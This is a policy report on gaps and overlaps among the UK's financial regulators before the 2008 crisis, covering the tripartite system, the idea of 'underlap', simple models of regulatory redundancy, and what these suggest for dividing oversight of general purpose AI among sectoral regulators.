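# Lessons from gaps in UK financial regulation for dividing oversight of general purpose AI

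## The UK's three financial authorities and what "underlap" means

From 1997 to 2013, three public bodies shared responsibility for the stability of the UK's financial system, an arrangement known as the tripartite system. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual firms, the Bank of England oversaw the system as a whole, and the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, was responsible for the legal framework and answered to Parliament. The financial crisis that began in 2007 exposed necessary work that none of the three had been doing, and senior officials started to call the problem "underlap". A similar problem may now be developing in the oversight of artificial intelligence. A few companies build AI models that hospitals, banks, schools and many other organisations use, and each regulator oversees only part of that use.

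### Why banks are fragile, and how governments regulate them

Banks make their money by "lending long and borrowing short", in the words of the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009). A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment and lends the money for years, as mortgages or business loans. It keeps only a small part of its assets in a form it can pay out at once, which is enough on an ordinary day. If a large share of depositors ask for their money at the same time, the bank has to sell loans quickly at poor prices or stop paying.

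Depositors know this, so once others begin to withdraw, it is rational for each depositor to withdraw too (Daripa, Kapur and Wright, 2013, *Labour’s Record on Financial Regulation*). A run can therefore bring down a bank whose loans are sound. Deposit insurance removes this reason to withdraw, but the risk each bank takes is hard to price, and a bank that pays too little for its insurance has an incentive to take too much risk. This problem is one of the standard arguments for supervising banks.

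Microprudential regulation is supervision of the financial soundness of individual firms. Its main tool is a minimum level of capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Accord of 1988, an international agreement among bank supervisors, set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk.

Conduct regulation deals with how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. *The Turner Review*, the Financial Services Authority's own study of the crisis, gives fair sales practices and insider trading as examples. In the best-known British case before 1997, salespeople working on commission in the late 1980s and early 1990s persuaded many people to leave their employers' pension schemes for personal ones, which often left them worse off in the long run. Conduct and soundness can be connected, because a lender that pushes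 loans too aggressively harms its customers and also builds up bad debts.

Macroprudential regulation is oversight of risks to the financial system as a whole. It needs separate attention because an action that is prudent for one bank can harm the system when many banks take it at once. Suppose a bank has £100 million of assets and £5 million of capital, and must keep its capital at 5% of assets. If it loses £2 million, its remaining £3 million of capital supports only £60 million of assets, so unless it can raise new capital it must sell £38 million of the £98 million it has left. If most banks suffer similar losses in the same month, they all sell at once and prices fall. Because banks value many of their assets at market prices, the fall causes further losses and forces more sales.

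Daripa and colleagues contrast this mechanism with the more familiar domino effect, in which one bank's default causes its creditors to fail. Simulations tend to find that domino effects are small, and Daripa and colleagues suggest that thinking in these terms may have led regulators to underestimate the danger. A macroprudential regulator would act earlier and on all firms. The UK government's *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010) gives the example of making all firms hold more capital while credit is growing fast.

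### The division of 1997

Before 1997, the UK divided financial supervision among several bodies, mostly by type of firm. The Bank of England supervised banks, the Building Societies Commission supervised building societies (mortgage lenders owned by their members), and a division of the Department of Trade and Industry supervised most insurers. In securities and investment, industry bodies regulated their own members, overseen by the Securities and Investments Board. These boundaries made less and less sense as banks bought stockbrokers and building societies turned into banks.

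Gordon Brown, the new Chancellor of the Exchequer (the minister who heads the Treasury), announced the reform on 20 May 1997. He told Parliament that the two-tier system for investment business was inefficient, confused investors and did not allocate responsibilities clearly (Hansard, 1997). He argued that firms now ran themselves as groups across banking, securities and insurance, so regulators should look at them in the same way. He complained that a single bank could have to report to five separate regulators. He planned to bring the regulation of all three industries "together under one roof", in an enlarged Securities and Investments Board that soon became the FSA.

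This was, on its own terms, a fairly strong case for merging regulators. But the reform also divided two jobs that the Bank had previously done for banks. Brown said in two sentences that the Bank would remain responsible for the stability of the whole system and the new body would be responsible for prudential supervision. Daripa and colleagues judge that the government never fully set out its reasons for the redesign, though Labour's election manifesto had mentioned the pensions scandal. Edward George, the Bank's governor, said in a speech that year that no single model of regulation fitted all cases for all time.

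The Bank was also occupied with the other half of the package, its new power to set interest rates. Most of the Bank of England's *Changes at the BoE* (1997) concerns this power. In it, Peter Rodgers, the Bank's secretary, wrote that the changes were the most important at the Bank since its nationalisation in 1946.

Supervision of banks passed to the FSA on 1 June 1998, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1998). The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 then gave the FSA four objectives: to maintain confidence in the financial system, promote public awareness of it, protect consumers and reduce financial crime. It was unclear whether "confidence" included macroprudential work. The Bank's duty towards stability became statutory only with the Banking Act 2009.

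In June 1997 the Conservative MP David Willetts pointed out that the hardest decisions would be whether to let a failing bank collapse or rescue it to protect the financial system. He asked whether the Chancellor, the new regulator or the Governor of the Bank of England would make them. Alistair Darling, then a Treasury minister, replied that legislation would make the position clear, and that in such cases the public and the banks "need to know where responsibility lies" (Hansard, 1997).

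### The memorandum and the Standing Committee

The three bodies set out their working arrangements in a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement between public bodies on who does what, usually without legal force. They signed the first version in 1997 and revised it in March 2006. The Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding for Financial Stability* (2006), which announced the revision, called the original "robust and effective" and attributed the update to developments in markets and crisis planning. The run on the mortgage lender Northern Rock happened eighteen months after the revision.

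The revised *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006) between HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority is based on four principles: clear accountability, transparency, avoidance of duplication and regular exchange of information. Each authority was to have a clearly defined role, to prevent "second guessing, inefficiency and the unnecessary duplication of effort". None of the principles required the three authorities to check that their combined roles covered everything.

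The authorities' duties followed the division made in 1997. The FSA authorised and supervised firms and markets. If a firm was in trouble, the FSA could, for instance, change its capital requirements or help it find a private investor. The Bank oversaw payment systems, managed the daily supply of money to markets and maintained "a broad overview of the system as a whole", on the reasoning that its market contacts might make it the first to spot trouble. In exceptional circumstances, it could also lend or take other official action to stop one firm's problems from spreading.

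The Treasury was responsible for the structure of regulation and the legislation behind it, and for accounting to Parliament when something serious went wrong. It had no operational responsibility for the other two authorities' activities, and the text barred it from being involved in them. They were to alert it to possible problems, but they decided when an alert was necessary. The Treasury, which would have to find any public money needed, therefore relied heavily on them to recognise when a problem was serious.

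Several arrangements linked the three authorities. The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability sat on the FSA's board, and the FSA's chairman sat on the Bank's governing body. The Bank and the FSA also seconded staff to each other. When both needed the same data about firms, they agreed which of them would collect it so that firms did not have to report it twice.

The Standing Committee on Financial Stability sat above this. Darling told Parliament (Hansard, 1998) that its formal members were the Chancellor, the Governor and the FSA's chairman, though their deputies normally attended the monthly meetings, and that the Treasury provided the secretariat. Any of the three could call an urgent meeting. In a crisis, the principals themselves would meet, and the Bank and the FSA would each give the Treasury its own assessment of how serious the situation was and what the options were.

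The 2006 memorandum partly answered Willetts's question. It gave the Chancellor the final say on any support operation that went beyond the Bank's published terms for dealing in the money markets. On other matters the committee worked by agreement, and each authority kept its own formal responsibilities. The memorandum described the committee as the principal forum for agreeing policy and coordinating action. Mervyn King, who was Governor during the crisis, saw its role as weaker, telling MPs in 2009 that the tripartite was "not a decision-making body" and existed to share information about what each player was doing.

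### Where the word "underlap" comes from

King was speaking to the Treasury Committee's inquiry into the banking crisis. Parliament's list of hearings dates his appearance to 26 February 2009, a day after that of Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman. The CFO's *More eyes on the prize* quotes Turner at some length. MPs had asked who was responsible for watching the business strategy of the financial industry as a whole. Turner quoted Paul Tucker, soon to be the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, who had said that between the Bank and the FSA there was "so much desire to avoid overlap that there was an underlap". The FSA had concentrated on individual firms and whether their structures, systems and processes were in order, and too little effort had gone into the overall picture.

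Turner concluded that "in future it is much better to have an overlap than an underlap". He wanted both the FSA and the Bank to have formal responsibility for financial stability and to take part in the argument about what was going on and what to do about it.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee was warier of shared responsibility. Reporting that July, it counted five bodies with a formal responsibility for financial stability where previously there had been none, and it still found the allocation of decisions "a muddle". Its test for any new system was "Who gets fired?" The two positions were closer than they seem, because much of what Turner said concerned joint analysis of risks, where debate between two institutions can be useful. The committee was mainly concerned with action, where one responsible body may wait for the other to act. They did disagree about the formal duty, which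 Turner wanted both institutions to have.

The new UK government, which had decided to abolish the tripartite system, published the official definition of underlap in July 2010. Its paper credits the term to Turner and Tucker and describes underlap as a phenomenon in which macroprudential analysis and mitigation "fell between the gaps in the UK regulatory system". According to the paper, no single institution had the responsibility, authority and powers to monitor the whole system, identify dangerous trends and respond.

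Central Banking's *UK FSA chairman slams past regulatory mistakes* reports a speech in which Turner said that neither institution had been responsible for overall stability risks. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the memorandum, which gave the Bank that overview. The 2010 paper says more precisely that the Bank had a nominal responsibility but lacked the tools to carry it out. The Bank of England's *Crisis and crash lessons for regulation* quotes another explanation from Turner, which concerns habit more than law. He said the two institutions were "so keen to concentrate on their own specific responsibility", which for the Bank meant monetary policy.

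These accounts describe different faults, and fixing one may not fix another. This report therefore uses "underlap" more broadly than the 2010 paper did, to mean any risk or task that no regulator deals with, whether because of the law, habit, missing powers or information, or the lack of anyone to take charge. "Overlap" means a risk or task for which two or more regulators are each responsible.

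### The same question for general purpose AI

General purpose AI means a model that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time. The developer is the company that builds the model, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it in a product or service. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, a bank uses the same model to answer customers' questions about loans, and a school uses it to comment on pupils' essays. These three deployers rely on one developer, but each answers to at least one sectoral regulator, a body responsible for one industry or one type of harm. If the model tends to invent facts, the same fault is present in all three places, but the health regulator sees an error in a patient's record, the financial regulator sees a misleading answer about a loan, and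 the schools inspectorate sees poor feedback.

Each regulator might handle its own case well, but none would necessarily be responsible for examining the model, asking the developer to fix it, or noticing that the three cases had a common cause. The FSA's supervisors were in a comparable position when they looked at banks one at a time. Evidence is needed to judge how far the comparison holds, since a language model is not a bank and the UK has far more than three regulators with some claim to oversee AI. But the practical question is a wider form of the one Willetts asked in 1997, namely who should be responsible for what when one technology falls within many remits.

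## How gaps between regulators arise

Different causes of underlap need different remedies. A new legal power, for instance, does not help a regulator that is unaware of the problem.

### Five kinds of gap

One invented example can illustrate five kinds of gap, each with its own cause. In some country, a products regulator oversees goods that shops sell, a fire authority inspects buildings, and a transport regulator oversees roads and railways. A company starts renting out batteries for electric bicycles, and some of the batteries catch fire.

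The products law covers sales but not rentals, so neither the products regulator nor anyone else has authority over the batteries. This is a perimeter gap. Such gaps often appear when lawmakers define a regulator's remit by the form of a business and businesses then change their form. In a perimeter gap, every regulator's lawyers advise that it cannot act. Closing the gap takes legislation, or an order from ministers if an earlier law lets them extend the remit.

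A regulator's view of its own remit is weak evidence of what the law allows. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, gives American examples of "under-reaching". The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration maintained for many years that it had no authority over tobacco, before claiming that it did. Agencies may prefer to stay out of controversial areas, so an apparent gap in the law can instead be an agency's reluctance to use its powers.

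Suppose the legislature extends the products law to rentals. The products regulator could now recall the batteries, and the fire authority could ban charging in hallways. But the products regulator sees hallway fires as a building problem, while the fire authority sees faulty batteries as a product problem. This is an ownership gap, in which each body has a relevant power but none has staff, a budget or a plan for the problem. Those signs make the gap fairly easy to check for. The remedy is to name one body as the owner, publicly enough that it will be blamed for a failure.

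Ministers then give the fire authority the job of preventing battery fires, but the law allows it only to publish advice. The authority issues three warnings, and the company ignores them. Powers gaps like this one arise because a minister can assign responsibility by letter, while granting powers usually requires legislation and meets resistance from the firms concerned. The Bank of England's oversight of the whole financial system before 2008 had the same weakness. One useful test is what a body could do if everybody ignored its warnings. It needs either tools of its own or the right to direct a body that has them.

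Meanwhile, hospitals have been reporting burns to a health regulator, which can see the numbers rising. The products regulator, which could order a recall, has received four complaints. Confidentiality law may prevent the health regulator from sharing its figures, or it may not realise that anyone else needs them. Regulators find it hard to notice an information gap between them because neither knows what it is missing. One way to look for such a gap is to list the decisions each regulator may have to make, the facts it would need and who holds them. Permission to share information may not be enough, because the holder must also recognise that the information matters. A duty to report specified facts depends less on that judgement.

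Finally, a command gap arises when regulators disagree about what to do in a crisis and nobody can settle the disagreement. Suppose a warehouse full of batteries burns beside a railway. The fire authority wants to stop the trains, and the transport regulator wants to keep them running to take people away. Both know about the fire, have powers and regard it as their business, but nobody can decide between them. Such a gap can stay hidden for years, because in ordinary times the bodies can take weeks to agree. A crisis exercise will expose it if someone keeps asking who decides when two bodies disagree. The government can close it by deciding in advance who takes charge and under what conditions.

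### Why regulators leave shared problems alone

Ownership gaps are the most puzzling, because a regulator could act but does not. In 2003 the legal scholar William Buzbee offered an explanation he called the "regulatory commons", by analogy with common land that everyone uses and nobody maintains. When a harm affects many people a little and many regulators each have some authority over it, none of them has much reason to go first. A regulator is unlikely to be blamed for the status quo or to get much credit for acting, and other regulators' decisions, which it cannot control, may make its rules ineffective. Buzbee's argument gives a reason to expect too little regulation where authority is fragmented, whereas many writers on public choice, the economic study of politics, had expected regulators to do too much.

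Gersen used the word "underlapping" in the title of a 2006 article on administrative law, three years before Adair Turner used "underlap" in front of MPs. A later chapter by Gersen classifies grants of authority by exclusivity (whether the legislature gives authority to one agency or several) and completeness (whether that authority covers the whole field or only part of it). A field can therefore have overlap in one part and underlap in another. Vague laws can produce either, since a law that leaves unclear whether two agencies both have authority may also leave unclear whether either does. A legislature might leave a boundary vague on purpose so that agencies develop expertise and compete for authority. This works only if agencies want more authority, and Gersen reports mixed evidence that they do.

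In practice, agencies often avoid competing. *Duplicative Delegations* (Marisam, 2011) found that American law is full of provisions that could reasonably be read as giving the same authority to different agencies, mostly by accident or as a side effect of other aims. Marisam also described "antiduplication institutions", arrangements that help agencies avoid doing the same work twice. These save money and prevent conflict, but they may also help create ownership gaps if agencies learn to leave alone anything that looks like another agency's responsibility. This fits Paul Tucker's remark that the wish to avoid overlap had produced an underlap.

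### Finding a risk and acting on it

Engineers duplicate things on purpose. Gersen mentions cars with both seat belts and airbags, and airliners that can usually land safely after losing an engine. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that governments could likewise use duplication to guard against the failure of a single agency.

Basic arithmetic supports Landau. If n regulators each look for a risk, and each independently finds it with probability p, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.6, that chance is 0.4 with one regulator, 0.16 with two and 0.064 with three.

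Independence is a strong assumption, since regulators read the same reports and often share the same theories. Suppose instead that none of them can see one risk in five, and that each independently finds any other risk with probability 0.75. One regulator alone still finds 60% of risks. The chance that all n regulators miss a risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25^n, which is 0.25 for two regulators and about 0.21 for three. It never falls below 0.2, however many regulators search. A second regulator with different data and methods is therefore worth more than several that work like the first.

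The arithmetic also depends on regulators searching as hard together as they would alone. If having a partner reduces each one's chance of success from 0.6 to less than about 0.37, the pair will miss the risk more often than a single regulator would have. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a legislature or other political principal that decides how many agencies to give a task, and agencies that choose their own policies or levels of effort. In Gersen's account, each agency generally makes less effort when others share the task. Redundancy still helps a legislature whose aims are far from those of the agencies, because it brings policy closer to what the legislature wants. When their aims are close, free-riding makes the outcome worse than with one agency. Over repeated rounds, the threat of closing an agency down can make even agencies with different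 aims from the legislature's compete.

Once regulators have found a risk, one of them still has to act. Suppose that all n regulators know about the risk and that action by one is enough. Each gains b if the risk is dealt with, whoever does the work. A regulator that acts loses c, which includes things like staff time, a quarrel with the industry and embarrassment if the alarm proves false. Assume that c is less than b, that the regulators are identical, and that they decide at the same time without consulting each other. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, because each regulator would rather another acted.

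A sole owner compares b − c with nothing, and always acts. With two or more regulators, consider the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which all of them act with the same probability and none could do better by changing its behaviour. Let q be the probability that any one regulator stays out. Acting yields b − c for certain. Staying out yields b unless the other n − 1 regulators all stay out too, so on average it is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)). A regulator is willing to leave the choice to chance only if the two options are worth the same:

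b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q^(n−1) = c/b and q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The probability that none of the n regulators acts is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, this probability is 0.04 for two regulators, 0.09 for three and 0.17 for ten. With ten regulators, each acts only about 16% of the time.

The game also has equilibria in which one particular regulator acts and the rest stay out. Naming an owner in advance selects one of these equilibria. The arrangement should need little enforcement, because the other regulators will stay out if they expect the owner to act, and acting is then in the owner's own interest.

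The calculation overstates the incentive to act because it gives every regulator the full benefit b, however many share the problem. If a regulator acts mainly to avoid blame, and ten regulators would split the blame equally, the benefit to each falls to a tenth of b. That is less than the cost of acting, so nobody acts. This is roughly the problem Buzbee calls the regulatory commons.

We can combine the two models by assuming that a regulator tells the others as soon as it finds the risk. The table uses p = 0.6 and c/b = 0.2.

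| Number of regulators | Chance that nobody finds the risk | Chance that nobody acts on a known risk, with no owner | Chance that someone deals with the risk, with no owner | Chance that someone deals with the risk, with a named owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Over 0.99 |

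With these numbers, overlap helps even when no regulator is responsible for responding, because a single regulator misses the risk so often. The benefit peaks at four regulators, and beyond that the extra hesitation outweighs the extra searching. If acting costs more, adding even a second regulator can do harm. When the cost is 60% of the benefit, two regulators with neither responsible for responding deal with the risk 54% of the time, less often than one regulator alone.

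In every row with more than one regulator, the best arrangement is for all of them to search and one to be responsible for acting. This would partly satisfy both Turner, who wanted overlapping analysis, and the Treasury Committee, which wanted to know who would be fired. The arrangement depends on the regulators sharing what they find and on each having its own reason to search.

### What overlap costs

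Another argument for overlapping rules is that they provide insurance. *The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) compares them to a diversified portfolio, which makes sense when nobody knows which rule will work. It also points out that overlapping rules may be substitutes or complements. A second rule is a backup if either rule would prevent the harm on its own, but not if each works only alongside the other.

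The most visible burden falls on firms that must answer to several regulators. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues found that private contractors in partnerships with government in China had higher compliance costs where bureaucratic redundancy was greater. Rules can also conflict. One regulator might tell a bank to delete customers' records after a year, while another tells it to keep them for five. Gersen notes that agencies administering the same statute may interpret it differently, which leaves companies and courts to sort out the conflict.

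Overlap can protect regulators from capture, since an industry has to influence several agencies instead of one. But firms that can choose their regulator may be able to move to a more lenient one instead. American banks can choose between a state charter and a national one, which determines who supervises them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous regulators increased their scrutiny of its property valuations and criticised one type of mortgage it offered.

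Such choices make it hard to tell whether one regulator is more lenient than another or simply oversees different banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by studying state-chartered banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining, usually every 12 or 18 months, under arrangements that followed the 1994 Riegle Act. The timetable did not depend on a bank's condition, so the study could compare how two supervisors applied the same rules to the same bank. Each examination produced a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

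The 2013 version of the paper covers 6,626 banks and about 45,000 examinations between 1996 and 2010. On average, federal supervisors rated banks about 0.1 points worse than state supervisors did, roughly a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time. Federal supervisors made 62% of the 5,946 downgrades, and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal decisions. The difference was largest in management ratings, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

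State supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests they were protecting the local economy when banks most needed scrutiny. Supervisors with weaker training and less experience also tended to be more lenient. The data did not support the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

Leniency may have done harm. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures. For an individual bank, a gap one standard deviation wider predicted a 40% higher likelihood of later severe distress. The paper notes that treating these links as causal requires further assumptions, since states with lenient supervisors may differ in other ways. The rotation gives strong evidence that the supervisors differed in strictness, but weaker evidence that leniency caused harm.

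The study also compared rotation with the earlier arrangement, in which federal and state supervisors oversaw these banks at the same time. After rotation began, the banks' ratings improved by about 0.08 points relative to similar banks outside the scheme. The study interprets this as greater leniency, assuming that the stricter supervisor's view had prevailed when both were present. If this is right, regulators who take turns dilute the stricter standard that joint supervision can preserve.

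### Merging regulators or coordinating them

Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that merging the regulators would not solve all of these problems. They prefer the term "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy" because agencies often handle different parts of a larger task rather than duplicate each other's work. They quote President Obama's complaint that the Interior Department was in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. A single salmon department would end that division but create others, for example with whoever regulates dams.

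A merger also moves some boundaries inside the new agency, where tasks compete for the same staff and attention. One agency might both answer consumer complaints and watch for slow-building dangers. Its managers can count the complaints they resolve each month, but successful monitoring may have no visible result, and if something goes wrong years later, it will be unclear whether more monitoring would have helped. If ministers judge the agency by visible results, managers can make it look better by moving staff time from monitoring to complaints. Even conscientious managers will tend to neglect monitoring, and stronger rewards for visible results make this worse.

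*Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) derives a similar result for an agency whose overseer can observe only some of its effort and can veto its new rules. Oversight can improve regulation, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest. One response is to give the neglected task to a separate body with its own budget. Another is to have a competing agency monitor the one with many goals, as the legal scholar Eric Biber proposed in 2009 for agencies managing public land.

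Freeman and Rossi favour coordination, which they think can preserve the benefits of overlap, such as competition between agencies, while reducing conflicts. The mildest tool is optional consultation. Stronger tools require an agency to consult another agency, respond publicly to its comments or get its agreement before acting. Agencies can also write rules jointly or sign memoranda of understanding, which Freeman and Rossi want to make more visible. The president can coordinate agencies through councils and the central review of regulations.

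These tools suit different gaps. Compulsory consultation can bring out information that one agency holds and another needs. A memorandum can name the agency responsible for a task, though some of the tasks divided up in the UK's 2006 memorandum were still left undone. The UK later made coordination between its financial regulators a legal duty. Joint rules address conflicts, and a central authority can fill a command gap. But agencies generally cannot give each other authority that the legislature has withheld, so perimeter gaps and most powers gaps remain however well the agencies cooperate.

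## System-wide risk before 2008: warnings without powers

In the years before 2008, UK banks lent far more than their customers deposited. They borrowed the difference from investors who could stop lending at short notice, and held little capital against losses. The Bank of England published descriptions of parts of this problem before the crisis, but it had no power to set rules for banks. The FSA had that power, but it mainly looked at firms one at a time.

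### How the risk built up

Much of the money came from abroad. China, Japan and the oil exporters saved more than they invested at home and put much of the surplus into government bonds, which pushed down the return on safe assets. Government bonds paid more than 3% a year above inflation in 1990, but less than 2% by the mid-2000s. In *The Turner Review*, the Financial Services Authority argued that low returns encouraged rapid lending, especially on homes, and led pension funds and insurers to seek investments that paid even slightly more than government bonds. Banks met this demand through securitisation, bundling loans and selling investors bonds backed by the repayments.

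UK mortgage debt rose from 50% of GDP to more than 80% in the decade to 2007, and commercial property prices rose by 51% in the five years to June 2007. According to the Bank of England's *Rebuilding confidence in the financial system*, the gap between what banks lent to customers and what customers deposited grew from zero at the turn of the century to over £700 billion in the first half of 2008.

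Banks filled the gap by selling securitised mortgages and by raising wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from other banks, investment funds and companies. Securitisation played a small part in UK mortgages before 2000, but by 2007 it funded about 18% of them. Much wholesale funding is short-term. A bank that finances a 25-year mortgage with three-month loans has to renew its borrowing about a hundred times. Deposit insurance gives professional lenders no reason to keep lending when they worry about the bank. American funds were large buyers of British securitised loans, so a loss of confidence in the United States could cut off mortgage funding in Britain. The Financial Services Authority named Northern Rock, Bradford & Bingley, Alliance and Leicester and HBOS as banks that had grown rapidly while relying more and more on these markets.

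Leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its capital, also rose, and the capital rules did little to stop it. Under the 1988 Basel Accord a mortgage counted at half its value, so £100 of mortgages required £4 of capital, while £100 of ordinary company loans required £8. A bank that moved from company loans into mortgages could double its assets without raising new capital.

The rules based capital requirements for the bonds and other assets that banks traded on "value at risk", an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a short period, usually based on recent price movements. When markets were calm, the estimate fell and banks needed less capital. Tucker (2009), in *Comments occasioned by the Turner Review*, recalled that the Bank of England had discussed this flaw several years before the crisis. Meanwhile, trading was expanding. The balance sheets of 16 of the world's largest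 financial groups, including Barclays, HSBC and RBS, more than doubled between 2000 and early 2007, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2007).

Each bank's managers could reasonably plan to sell assets if funding became scarce. But many other banks had the same plan, and a rush to sell would set off the spiral of falling prices described earlier.

### What the Bank of England warned about

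In July 2006 the Bank of England reorganised its half-yearly assessment of the financial system around six vulnerabilities. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2006) listed the low reward investors were accepting for bearing risk, financial imbalances between the major economies, rising company debt, high household debt in the UK, the growing importance of the largest financial groups, and dependence on payment and settlement systems. It also noted that UK banks seemed to be increasingly using wholesale funding to pay for risky positions.

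The Bank described the risks as remote, though somewhat higher than before. It estimated that in an extreme scenario some of the vulnerabilities could each cost the major UK banks close to a year's profits, which would leave their capital largely intact. The estimate assumed that banks would not adjust their balance sheets after a shock. The Bank also acknowledged that its method captured bad loans better than shortages of liquidity (cash, or assets a bank can quickly turn into cash). The model therefore left out much of the forced selling and loss of funding that did so much damage from 2007.

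The next report, in April 2007, contained a better warning. The Bank of England discussed problems in American subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) and pointed out that lenders who sell their loans have less reason to check the borrower. The buyers may know little about the borrowers and rely too heavily on credit ratings. If buyers disappeared, banks could be left with loans they had planned to sell. The Bank thought similar trouble in a larger market, such as company debt, could be more serious, and that several vulnerabilities occurring together could have a material effect.

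This was close to what happened a few months later. But the Bank began the same report by calling the UK financial system "highly resilient", and it did not include dependence on wholesale funding among the six vulnerabilities. It noted that this dependence had grown, but added that banks relied less on the riskier short-term kind. It considered problems with UK mortgages unlikely.

Its evidence of resilience also relied on measures that look best at the top of a boom. The major banks' median return on equity was 22%, their capital was well above the minimum, and the price of insurance against their default was low. Adair Turner later told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the price of such insurance had kept falling until about June 2007, when it was near its lowest ever. He said it had failed almost entirely as a forward indicator of risk.

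The Bank's priorities for action were better stress tests by firms, stronger payment and trading systems, and improved crisis planning. It was also examining liquidity standards with the FSA. None of the priorities would have directly required banks to hold more capital or slow their lending. *A new approach to assessing risks to financial stability* (Haldane, Hall and Pezzini, 2007) explained the Bank's position that same month. It said that a central bank that does not supervise banks has "few direct policy levers", so it depends on indirect tools such as publishing its view of the risks. The FSA was responsible for capital and liquidity rules, and the Bank could advise on their design where they affected the whole system.

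The Bank itself had noticed an obvious weakness in persuasion. In 2006 it wrote that a firm which thought risk was underpriced might still hesitate to pull back, because it would lose profits and market share to competitors that carried on. After markets seized up in the summer of 2007, the Bank of England (2007) reported that its contacts had thought the reward for risk too low but were afraid to go against the rest of the market. These firms already believed the warning and had little need of another, but a rule that also applied to their competitors might have helped.

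The deputy governor John Gieve said that neither firms nor authorities had anticipated the "speed and ferocity" of the adjustment (Langton, 2007, *Repricing of risk tests resilience of financial system, Bank of England says*).

### What the FSA looked at

The FSA already had the power to impose requirements on individual banks. Its staff assessed each firm and gave it a programme for reducing its risks, but these programmes tended to focus more on organisation, systems and reporting lines than on whether the firm's business made sense. Turner told MPs that the FSA had explicitly regarded questioning a firm's overall strategy as outside its function, which surprised him when he arrived as chairman in 2008.

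The Financial Services Authority traced this approach to a belief that markets mostly correct themselves and that a firm's managers can judge its risks better than a regulator. The same belief shaped how it vetted applicants for senior jobs, checking their honesty but leaving firms to judge their competence. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, of roughly 51,700 applications since 2001, the FSA investigated 616 in detail because of adverse information and refused four.

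Bank supervision also focused more on conduct than on financial soundness. In October 2004, in the middle of a mortgage boom, the FSA took over regulating mortgage lending and advice, but nobody had asked it to decide whether the country's total mortgage debt was growing too fast. Most of its work on banks' soundness went into agreeing and introducing Basel II, the successor to the 1988 accord. Turner said the twelve years of talks on Basel II had dealt at length with how much capital one type of asset should need relative to another, but hardly at all with how much capital banks should hold in total.

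The FSA could tighten prudential rules when it saw a need. Between 2002 and 2004 it made major changes to how it supervised insurers' finances, and it later credited those changes with helping insurers through the crisis. Years of economic calm had made a similar effort for banks seem unnecessary.

### Responsibility in one place and tools in another

According to *The Turner Review*, published by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the Bank of England had done some excellent analysis but concentrated on its inflation target, and the analysis did not lead to any policy to offset the risks. The FSA had concentrated on individual firms. Macroprudential work "fell between two stools", and the FSA considered this far more important to the origins of the crisis than any particular lapse in supervising a firm. That judgement is striking from the body that supervised firms, but it is also convenient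 because it moves some of the blame elsewhere.

In July 2010 the UK government complained that no single institution had the responsibility, authority and powers to watch the whole system. This complaint combined two of the gaps defined earlier. The FSA had mainly an ownership gap, because it could set capital requirements for banks but did not treat the growth of credit across the system as its responsibility. The Bank studied the whole system but could not make banks act on its findings, which was mainly a powers gap.

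The division is not exact. In 2009 the Treasury proposed extra powers to give the FSA "clearer legal authority" to make rules for the stability of the wider system, which suggests that its existing authority was open to argument. The Bank also did not always press issues when it could have. The distinction still matters because the two gaps needed different remedies. Before 2007, ministers could have addressed the FSA's gap by telling it that excessive credit growth was its responsibility, while the Bank's gap required new tools or a right to direct the FSA.

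The Banking Act 2009 made the Bank of England legally responsible for contributing to financial stability and gave it new powers to deal with failing banks, but no means of restraining a boom. Mervyn King, the Governor, compared the Bank to a church "whose congregation attends weddings and burials but ignores the sermons in between". He told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he had asked what the Bank was expected to do and had received no adequate answer. He said he would be content only to publish reports and make speeches, as long as MPs understood this and did not later ask why the Bank had failed to act. In 2010 the UK government concluded that assigning responsibility without powers had entrenched the original problem.

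King's argument about powers is persuasive, but he had been Governor since 2003, and the Bank was harder to blame if it had lacked tools. He also told the committee that the Bank had "made a mistake" before 2007 in not intruding on the FSA's role, especially over smaller firms. The Bank could have learned more about those firms without any new law, so his admission suggests that it lacked information as well as powers.

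*The Turner Review* set out several ways to connect the Bank's analysis to the FSA's tools. The Bank could write formally to the FSA about system-wide risks, and the FSA would have to reply with what it had done. The Bank could also be allowed to order the FSA to act if the two disagreed. Or a joint committee could make the final decisions, which the FSA found attractive in principle. Under the first option, the FSA would have found it hard to ignore the risks but would have remained free to disagree with the Bank. Only the other two options would have given someone the power to settle a disagreement.

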